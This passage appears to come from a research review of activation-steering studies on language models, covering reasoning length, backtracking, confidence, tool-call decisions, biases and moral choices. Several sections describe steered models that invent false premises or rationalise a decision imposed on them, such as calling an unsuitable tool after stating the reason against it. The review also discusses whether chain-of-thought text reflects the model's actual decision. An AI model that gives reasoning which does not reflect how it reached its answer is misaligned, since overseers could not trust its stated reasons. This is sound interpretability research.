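| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

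Steering the model at a single token therefore produced at least 71% of the benefit of asking for a chain of thought, usually with much less text. It worked in the Qwen models even though the prompt contained a tag meant to turn off thinking. On a logical deduction task, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 26.8 points.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering mostly made little difference or did harm. Asking for a chain of thought gave accuracies of only 16–26% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. He et al. conclude that step-by-step reasoning isn't much use on GPQA, but a length limit may explain the low scores in both Qwen models. Their chain-of-thought responses averaged about 510 tokens with hardly any variation, so most were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The same limit may have lowered the Qwen models' chain-of-thought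 scores on GSM8K, which would make steering look better by comparison.

The chosen entries also beat a difference of means between the two kinds of prompt. On GSM8K, the difference of means reached 68.4% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 34.6% in Qwen3-4B (no real improvement) and 16.2% in Gemma-3-4B. He and colleagues attribute the gap to the sparse autoencoder separating reasoning from formatting and other side effects of the prompt. The gap may also arise because they chose the entries partly by how well those entries steered the model, but tuned only the strength for the difference of means. The result shows that better directions exist, but not that sparsity makes them better.

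It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the first word. Sinii and colleagues found that starting the answer with "To" produced about three quarters of the gain from a trained last-layer vector, and something similar could be happening here. To argue against a superficial explanation, He and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without reasoning. This prompt activated the feature even less than asking for an immediate answer did. The result is good evidence about what activates the feature, but it doesn't show how adding the feature changes the output. Giving the unsteered model the steered model's first word would directly test how much that word contributes.

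Finally, they suppressed the top 25 entries in Qwen3-4B while it wrote a chain of thought. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses became slightly longer. This suggests that accuracy depends on something in those 25 directions, but suppressing 25 other entries of similar strength might also lower it a lot. Only 4 of the top 25 candidates from GSM8K were also among the top 25 for logical deduction, so there may be several directions that start a chain of thought.

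### Backtracking and what fine-tuning adds

For *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, the researchers steered behaviours within the chain of thought. They used three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To choose a layer, they estimated from a gradient how much adding each vector would change the model's next-token predictions:

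$$\Delta L \approx u \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $u$ is the candidate vector and $L$ measures the change in the predictions. The estimate was highest in the middle layers. The researchers then steered the models on 50 tasks that they had not used to extract the vectors. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of the text showing each behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it.

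This shows that the vectors control what the models write. The researchers measured the share of text showing each behaviour, not whether the answers improved. They also scaled each vector to the length of the model's mean activation. Adding a vector that long could disrupt a model regardless of the vector's direction, so comparing the results with those from other vectors is important.

Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a vector for backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They had the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model write chains of thought, then had its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, read them. They averaged the base model's activations 8–13 tokens before each backtracking passage and subtracted its average activation over all the chains. These tokens usually fall near the start of the previous sentence, before any "Wait". They built a second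 vector the same way from the reasoning model's activations, and its cosine similarity with the first was about 0.74.

Adding either vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Several controls, including the mean activation and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem, had much weaker effects on the reasoning model. But random noise also noticeably increased the use of "Wait", and the text stayed coherent. Some of the extra backtracking in such experiments may therefore be a reaction to any disturbance of the model's activations.

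The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to the direction. Let $x$ be the activation's component along the direction, and suppose the log-odds of backtracking are $b + wx$. In the base model, $w$ would be close to zero, so increasing $x$ would have little effect. Fine-tuning would make $w$ positive, so the same increase would make backtracking more likely. What $x$ represents in the base model is unknown. It might indicate that the argument has run into trouble, which would be useful for predicting text even if the model doesn't act on it.

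The direction is a poor detector of backtracking because it is present in much of the reasoning model's ordinary text and sometimes absent when the model backtracks. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Unlike a feature that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, this direction affects the model's behavior but doesn't reliably predict it.

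Base models may still be able to backtrack, even though neither vector worked in the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, optimised vectors to make base models produce sentences that reasoning models had generated. They trained one vector for each type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and a general one for the overall style. As the base model generated text, a reasoning model processed the same text, and a classifier on the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The researchers steered only 12% of tokens.

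On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B from 37.8% to 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the reasoning model. Across GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark, the best combination closed 91% of the gap. Some of the percentages mean little because the gaps were small. In one 32-billion-parameter pair, closing 82% of the gap meant gaining 1.8 of 2.2 points.

The researchers conclude that base models already have most of the skills and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to use them. This fits the backtracking result, since in both cases the base model lacks the link between an internal signal and an action. But the experiment probably overstates how much the base model can do by itself, because the vectors came from the reasoning model's sentences and the reasoning model also determined when to apply them. Even with this help, Llama-3.1-8B fell 20 points short.

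### Reflection and the first word of a step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, introduced RISE, which looks for directions before anyone labels them, whereas people had named the behaviours discussed so far in advance. They split chains of thought from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model into steps, took the activation at the break after each step, and trained a small sparse autoencoder with 2,048 entries on these activations. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither. The researchers averaged the entries most active for reflection to get a reflection vector.

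They steered by rescaling the part of the activation that already lies along this vector, $w$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

With $w$ scaled to length 1, $\alpha = -1$ removes that part and $\alpha = 1$ doubles it. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign, but the reported counts and the worked example fit a plus sign.) On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the average number of reflection steps changed as follows:

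| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The vector affects reflection, and the effect extends to science and logic questions. But removing its direction completely still left 81% of the reflection steps, so most reflection doesn't depend on it, at least at the points where the researchers intervened.

Those points were the last layer, at the break between steps. An edit there can act only through the next word, as with Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector. RISE may therefore control little more than whether the next step starts with a word like "Wait". That can still have large effects, because the model continues from whatever it has written. But RISE's effect is weak evidence that a direction represents reflection itself.

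In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used their metric, ReasonScore, to find sparse-autoencoder features that are active when a model uses words typical of human reasoning. These features corresponded to uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and amplifying them made the chains of thought 20.5% longer.

They report that these features are present only in reasoning models, which seems to conflict with the backtracking direction from the base model. Both findings could be right, since an autoencoder entry and a difference of means are different vectors, and a behaviour may depend both on signals already in the base model and on new ones. Because the entries were chosen by vocabulary, some may also simply detect the words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how to check this by injecting tokens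 into a text and measuring how the features respond.

### Planned reasoning length

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether the length is already set when the reasoning begins. They trained a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the chain of thought, before the model had written anything. On held-out mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

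They then subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average on each of the four harder levels. The four difference-of-means vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, and longer for harder levels. Subtracting the same average from each makes the vectors more similar, but if the five averages were unrelated, the cosines would be only about 0.5. The averages must therefore lie almost on a line, in order of difficulty.

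Adding the mean of the four vectors lengthened the reasoning and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, while the final answer stayed about the same length. One mechanism is that adding the mean vector made the marker that ends the chain of thought less likely, and subtracting it made the marker more likely. Steering affected this marker much more than randomly chosen tokens.

Sheng and colleagues interpret this as planning. The steering experiment shows that the direction affects length. But they built the direction by contrasting hard problems with easy ones, so it could represent difficulty, and the model might reason for longer because the problem seems hard at each stage. A linear probe could then predict the length without the model having planned it. Predicting length among problems of the same difficulty would be a better test of planning. Even then, the opening activation is the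 same every time the model attempts a given problem, so it can't explain why one attempt runs longer than another.

### Confidence and commitment

Cheng and colleagues studied the point at which a model proposes an answer and either stops or keeps going, using three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1). For each model they computed a *confidence direction*, which separates proposals the model rated highly from those it rated poorly, and a *commitment direction*, which separates the final proposal in a chain of reasoning from earlier ones. As a control, they computed a third direction from the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But".

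They added each direction at a single token and measured the probability of a backtracking word after a proposal and the model's stated confidence from 0 to 9. The table shows how each measure differs between positive and negative steering.

| Outcome | Model | Confidence direction | Commitment direction | Backtracking-word direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of backtracking word | Olmo 3 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.786 |
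| | Qwen 3 | 0.645 | 0.641 | 0.954 |
| | Distilled R1 | 0.744 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| Stated confidence | Olmo 3 | 4.72 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| | Qwen 3 | 4.29 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| | Distilled R1 | 6.09 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

The confidence and commitment directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Yet the confidence direction, which the researchers built from answers to a different question, controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction had only 9–29% as much effect on stated confidence as the confidence direction did.

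Two perpendicular directions can affect the same output. Suppose the confidence direction is $(1, 0)$ and the commitment direction is $(0, 1)$. If adding a vector to the activations changes the log-odds of backtracking by its dot product with $w = (-2, -2)$, adding either direction lowers them by 2. If the corresponding vector for stated confidence is $(3, 0)$, only the confidence direction changes stated confidence.

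The one-way transfer therefore implies that confidence and commitment are different features, and that backtracking depends on both. It also suggests that confidence influences the decision to stop, while the decision has little effect on confidence. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation or vector, gives some support for this. In Olmo 3, it maps the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", and the commitment direction to connecting words and the marker that ends the reasoning, so the commitment direction seems closer to the output.

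The evidence from layers is mixed. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction worked best at layer 23 and the commitment direction at layer 43, but in the distilled model both worked best at layer 46. A more direct test would be to add the confidence direction and see whether later activations move along the commitment direction.

Cheng and colleagues ruled out the possibility that confident proposals tend to come later and the direction merely encodes position. A direction computed after balancing the positions of high- and low-confidence proposals kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. Steering with $v$ and $-v$ had opposite effects, so general disruption is also unlikely to explain the results. Disruption should have a similar effect for both signs, since the $\alpha^2$ term in the log-odds is the same for each.

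The evidence that unsteered models rely on the confidence direction is weaker. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, proposals further along this direction were more likely to be final (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, even though steering worked well. Models also sometimes stop because they have already spent a long time on the problem, not because they are confident.

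Changing the next word is also easier than ending the reasoning. The researchers added the confidence direction at the last token of proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, such as "Wait". The probability of a backtracking word fell by 48–71 percentage points, but the chance that the model finished reasoning within 128 tokens rose by only 10–26 points. In many cases, the model presumably carried on reasoning without the backtracking word.

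Steering every later token had a more lasting effect. After a mid-chain proposal, positive steering removed 4.2 further proposals and about 1,300 tokens on average, while negative steering added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it close to the original.

### Effects on accuracy

The large accuracy gains came mostly from models that weren't already reasoning step by step. When He and colleagues asked their models for a chain of thought, the same steering changed GSM8K accuracy by between −0.1 and +4.8 points. Steering along the direction mainly brings out an ability that the right prompt can also bring out.

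In models that already reason at length, the gains from longer reasoning are small. Sheng and colleagues found that positive steering raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5–2.4 points, depending on the model. The largest single gain was 5.8 points, on the 2024 AIME competition. Stronger steering brought no further improvement and sometimes made results worse. Galichin and colleagues report a 2.2% improvement with a 20.5% increase in length. The extra text alone may explain gains of this size. To show that the direction improves the reasoning itself, one would have to compare steering with another method that makes the reasoning equally long, such as blocking the marker that ends it.

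Steering can also remove much of a model's reasoning text with little measured loss of accuracy. In RISE, a confidence vector, optimised to make the next token more predictable, cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 by 63% and backtracking steps by 83%. Correct answers fell from 7 to 6 out of 30, but the test is too small to tell whether the loss was real. Combining three such vectors improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points and used 14% fewer tokens, but the researchers fitted the combination separately for each question, so it was not one fixed direction.

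In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues added the confidence direction weakly from the start of the reasoning on five benchmarks. The reasoning chains became 8–20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4–2.3 points. Accuracy fell more on hard problems, with Olmo 3 dropping from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the chains shortened by only about half as much. This makes sense if early doubts help the model find the right approach, while many later ones only lead it to check an answer it won't change.

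## Can one direction change what a model decides?

Steering a model's confidence or backtracking mostly changes how long it reasons, and only occasionally changes its conclusion. Researchers have also extracted directions for conclusions, such as "yes" or "call a tool", and for considerations that bear on a choice, such as altruism. Adding one of these directions often changes the decision. Some researchers argue that the model had made its choice before it began to reason, but their experiments don't establish whether it had.

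### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for *pre-committed answers*, which a model settles on before it writes its chain of thought. They tested five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but lack a reasoning model's extra training. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

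Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers saved the activation at the colon, before the model had written anything. They computed the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it answered "no". The table shows how well the resulting direction predicted the model's answers to 500 other questions per task (AUROC at the best layer).

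| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The highest-scoring probes do more than detect the correct answer. Models are usually right, so detecting the correct answer could be enough for a good score. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right. If those questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no", a perfect detector of the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of about 0.8 at most. The probe scored 0.988, so it must also predict many of the model's mistakes.

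The scores are lowest on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues attribute to models working out those answers during the chain of thought. Writing out the reasoning did help most on logical deduction, but their explanation doesn't fit the differences between models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on this task from 65% to 90%, yet that model has the highest early AUROC. Gemma 2 2B has the lowest, and reasoning didn't help it at all.

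They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced the chain of thought with "...", and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The models could therefore usually answer without the chain of thought, but they may not have chosen their answers before writing it, because they could also work the answer out from the question when asked to respond. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers on logical deduction, even though the probe's AUROC there was only 0.690.

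Replacing the chain of thought with a subtly wrong one had a much larger effect. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, it changed 52–78% of the answers. The text that follows an early activation can therefore often override what the activation contains.

### Flipping an answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it at every token the model wrote, at strengths of up to 20. They used questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For each question in the control condition, they drew a random vector of the same length at right angles to the answer direction.

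The answer direction flipped more answers than the control directions in every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because the random vectors flipped far fewer answers there, not because the answer direction was unusually effective. As the steering strength increased, the control flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, as expected if a disrupted model guesses on a yes-or-no question. A flip rate well above 50% is therefore stronger evidence that the direction changes the model's decision than an equal gap over the controls at lower flip rates. At high strengths, many responses contained no readable answer, and the flip rates exclude them.

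The steered models still wrote reasons for their answers, and GPT-5-mini judged whether those reasons were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Sometimes the model gave a false premise. Without steering, a model correctly rejected a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Other times, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether they are the cheapest. It repeated that they are, then answered "no".

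Steering seems to affect the answer both by changing the text that leads to it and by acting on the answer more directly. An invented premise suggests the first route, and a conclusion that contradicts the text suggests the second.

Cox and colleagues also take the invented premises as evidence against a general breakdown, since a model must still be able to reason to choose a falsehood that supports the new answer. But this argument applies to only a minority of the flips. In a random sample of 200, the judge found a false premise with a valid conclusion in 47, true premises with an invalid conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. (It labeled the other five sound, presumably by mistake, because all the answers were wrong.) The share with both faults grew with steering strength, so breakdown probably explains some of the flips.

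### Calling a tool

Models can often call *tools*, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call one. In their main benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the available tools can't help. They also used parts of a second benchmark, BFCL.

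Linear probes predicted the decision from the activation just before the first reasoning token. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dropped at around 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1.0 by the end. The early prediction matched that of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Some of this accuracy may come from cues in the prompts. In BFCL, questions that need a tool and questions with no suitable tool come from different parts of the benchmark, so a probe could partly be recognising which part a question came from. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, which makes a call impossible. A classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how much these cues contribute. When Mendi and Bent trained such a classifier on decisions about whether to speak, it did almost as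 well as their early probe.

To build a steering vector, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average early activation before a tool call and subtracted the average before a response without one. They applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the response. Adding the vector should induce tool calls, and subtracting it should suppress them. The table gives the flip rate at the greatest steering strength, on 100 held-out examples each for adding and subtracting.

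| Model and mode | When2Call, suppressed | When2Call, induced | BFCL, suppressed | BFCL, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

(A separate count of the same experiment gives 45 suppressed calls for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, not 49.)

GLM-Z1-9B was the easier model to steer on BFCL but looks resistant on When2Call. The researchers used steering strengths up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, because its activation vectors were much longer there, and only up to 12 everywhere else. The low rates on When2Call may therefore depend on the strength and layer as much as on the model.

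As a control, they added a vector of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic dataset. It flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. This is strong evidence that the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. However, they describe adding the control during generation, and if they didn't also add it while the model read the prompt, the comparison isn't fully matched.

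Without steering, the model also tended to reason for longer on the examples that steering flipped. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens where steering induced a call and 158 where it didn't. The difference went the same way in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though in one it was negligible. If models reason for longer when the choice is close, this fits the log-odds account, in which mild preferences flip first.

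### "Play baby shark"

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby shark", and the only available tool is `set_volume`. Before the model starts reasoning, the probe puts the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play songs and offers to adjust the volume.

With the vector added at a strength of 12, the reasoning begins almost the same way. The model writes that the tool adjusts the volume and that the request is about playing music. Then it writes "Wait", followed by the points that the user wants the song and that `set_volume` is the available function. The reasoning ends with the conclusion that the right action is to set the volume to 100, and the model makes that call.

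The steered model still has the facts, since it states the reason against calling the tool and then calls it anyway. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalising a decision that the vector has imposed. Alternatively, the vector may have made each step in favour of a call slightly more likely, and the model may then have called the tool because of the reasoning it had written. If an unsteered model given the same reasoning also set the volume to 100, the text would be enough to produce the decision.

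The model's text reads differently when steering suppresses a tool call. When a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model quickly called a search tool. The steered model wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether the city needed a state after it, and finally replied that the request was incomplete.

Two other language models sorted the responses by how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 When2Call responses in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. In 27 responses where steering suppressed a call, the reasoning contained extra hedging in 18, a fluent argument for the new decision in seven, and wavering in two.

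This contrast probably reflects the task more than how models rationalise. In most of the induced calls, no tool fits or information is missing, so a model arguing for the call almost always has to invent something or ignore a constraint. When it argues against a call, it can usually ask for more detail without stating anything false.

### Does the decision precede the reasoning?

Both studies show that early activations predict the decision and that adding a vector computed from them can change it. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the model decides first and reasons afterwards.

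A counterexample shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a model always reasons through its list of tools and calls one only if it finds a match. While reading the prompt, it also marks whether any tool resembles the request, and this mark later helps it find a match. A probe could read the mark and predict every call, even though the model decides only at the end of its reasoning. Adding the vector for the mark could make the model find a match that isn't there as it reasons. The result would look much like the baby shark example.

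The steering experiments can't rule this out because neither study changed only the initial state. Cox and colleagues added their vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs throughout the prompt and the response. In a 500-token response, the vector is added 500 more times after the reasoning starts, and each addition could affect the outcome. The flips therefore don't show that the initial state alone determines the choice.

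A better test would add the vector only at the last token of the prompt and then let the model continue without it. If the answer still flipped as often, the initial state would have a strong influence, though perhaps through the reasoning. Steering only the reasoning, or only the answer, would help separate direct effects on the answer from effects through the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may directly bias the choice of answer token, and leave this test to future work. The closest existing evidence comes from Tak and colleagues, who found that steering only the reasoning changed risky choices about as much as steering everything.

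The early dip in the tool-call probes is also ambiguous. The model may be reconsidering, or the information may remain in the prompt's activations, where attention can still retrieve it. In some tasks, a decision becomes readable only late in the reasoning. The evidence so far supports an early leaning that often survives the chain of thought. Calling this leaning a decision assumes that the reasoning could not have changed it, but the experiment with wrong chains of thought suggests that it often could.

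### Are reasoning models harder to steer?

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to correct an error caused by steering, but it also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on. Three comparisons seem to give conflicting results about which effect is larger.

| Models compared | What differs | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B with five instruction-tuned models | Training, size and architecture | Yes or no | Steering hardly beats the control in the reasoning model |
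| Qwen3-4B with and without thinking | Whether the model reasons before responding | Whether to call a tool | More flips with thinking |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Training | Whether to give a biased answer | Range of 5.0 points in the reasoning model, 37.5 in the other |

The first row comes from Cox and colleagues, who repeated their experiment on a single reasoning model. Early probes were weaker than in the instruction-tuned models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Even on that task, steering had little effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the chain of thought and less on any early leaning.

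The model's architecture may matter too. GPT-OSS-20B is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read the model's tool-call decisions early with probes, but they left it out of their steering experiments because they judged that this design needs a different steering technique. If they are right, the model's resistance to steering may have little to do with reasoning.

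Their comparison of Qwen3-4B's two modes avoids this problem because both modes use the same weights. But thinking mode produces hundreds more tokens, and every one is steered, so the higher flip rate may reflect a larger total intervention. The vector may also suit one mode better than the other. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that in a related model, Qwen3-8B, directions from thinking and no-thinking prompts didn't transfer between modes. If the tool-call vector came from thinking prompts, that alone could make it weaker in no-thinking mode.

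Liu and Sreedhar mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Llama model of the same architecture trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Their 470 questions cover 11 cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. Each question has a *lure*, an answer that the bias would favour. Liu and Sreedhar trained a linear probe on activations from before the response, then added the probe's direction to the activations on questions from three categories to which the models were vulnerable.

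In the instruction-tuned model, the share of lure answers rose steadily from 31% at a strength of 5 to 69% at −5, with no incoherent responses. In the reasoning-distilled model, it varied by at most 5 points across the strengths at one of the tested layers, with no consistent trend. The researchers tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. A linear probe could still decode the bias, so the failure to steer the model doesn't show that the information had disappeared.

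The steering strength may have been too low. Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed scale for both models and did not adjust it to the size of each model's activations. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, the best strength for vectors of equal length differed about tenfold between models. *CogBias* (2026) reports that steering cut cognitive biases by 26–32%, but that biases in judgement needed strong steering in early layers, while social biases responded to weak steering in the middle layers. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that a calibrated, multi-layer or nonlinear intervention would work.

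A reasoning model might also have less bias to steer. Over all 470 questions, the distilled model chose the lure 25.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 33.2%. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, the rate was 0.4% with reasoning training and 19.6% without. The reduction may not extend to every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes earlier work in which two reasoning models were less affected by a question's framing than other models were, but showed no comparable gain on other biases. Lower bias can't explain the weak steering, because the distilled model still often chose the lure on some of the questions that Liu and Sreedhar used.

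These results are compatible, because reasoning training could weaken the link between an early direction and the answer, while writing more text gives a vector more chances to influence that answer. Separating the two effects would require steering both models of a matched pair, with and without a chain of thought, at strengths scaled to their activations.

### Sharing money

A vector for a consideration, such as altruism, can change a model's decision without representing either option. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to respond altruistically or selfishly, averaged the activations over each response, and took the difference between the altruistic and selfish means. Then they added the vector at layer 20 while the model played six economic games.

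In the Dictator Game, the model receives 100 dollars and chooses how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 at a steering strength of 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3, while "utility" became rarer.

Subtracting the vector had a weaker effect. Choices became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below −2 the model offered more money in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

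Disruption is a simpler explanation for the reversal. An average gift of 15 dollars can fall by at most 15 but can rise by 85. If strong steering made the model pick amounts at random, it would give about 50 dollars on average, which would look like generosity. The responses did become less coherent at extreme strengths, with stated reasoning that didn't match the choice and occasional switches between English and Chinese. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect in each direction comes from disruption.

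Steering can also change the model's writing more than its decisions. In one game, the model has caused another player to lose 100 dollars and decides how much to pay in compensation. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave the model's responses, but increased the payment by only half.

In Sun and Zhang's Trust Game experiment, adding more of a forgiveness vector led the judge to rate the model's responses as more forgiving, but the model became less generous. In this game, any money the model sends to the other player triples, and that player decides how much to return. Sun and Zhang told the model that the other player had betrayed it before. With steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around 30 dollars as a cautious sign of trust. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties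 and focus on the possible gain from investing.

The vector may still have worked, because the training description of forgiveness includes restoring trust after someone has broken it, and a small first payment is a reasonable way to do that. But the result shows that a judge's rating of the text is a poor substitute for measuring the choice.

The model represented its expectations of others along a partly separate direction. When it predicted how much the other player would give, a vector built from such expectations changed the prediction more than the altruism vector did.

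### Moral history and moral context

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested whether someone's past conduct affects an unrelated moral choice. In one scenario, a model plays Alex, who has accidentally received a credit of 30 euros and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes something good, neutral or bad that Alex once did. In eight models with 1–9 billion parameters, a good history generally made the moral option more likely, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points. Bad histories had less effect.

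The researchers subtracted the average activation with a neutral history from the average with a good one, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on prompts with neutral histories. They scaled the vector to about 10% of the length of a typical activation. Adding it raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. The effect was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 tests, which covered adding and subtracting the vector in each of eight models. In seven of the eight models, adding the vector had a larger effect than describing a good deed in the prompt, and in four of them the difference was significant.

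As a stricter control than a random vector, they built a second direction from histories that were pleasant but had no moral content. The moral direction had a larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, so its effect isn't just a general response to good news. It may still be role-play, in which the vector makes Alex seem like a decent person and the model then chooses as a decent person would.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, how large the effect looks depends on the measure. Adding the vector multiplied the odds of the moral option by 12.1 but raised its average probability by only 0.8 percentage points. This can happen when a model is already almost certain to choose the moral option. Multiplying the odds by 12.1 raises a probability of 99.1% to just over 99.9%, so a large change in the odds changes very few decisions.

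The models in this experiment also couldn't rationalise their choices in writing, because La Cava and Tagarelli added the vector only to prompt tokens and read the probabilities of the three options immediately after the prompt. A direction can therefore change a moral choice without any written reasoning, though the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model reasoned first.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the details of the dilemma itself. They started with scenarios in which someone could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering, or made the victims members of the person's family. Each change made most of the 22 models more willing to break the rule, typically by 5–15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, family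 ties had the largest effect (12.2 points) and explicit benefits the smallest (8.3), whereas explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

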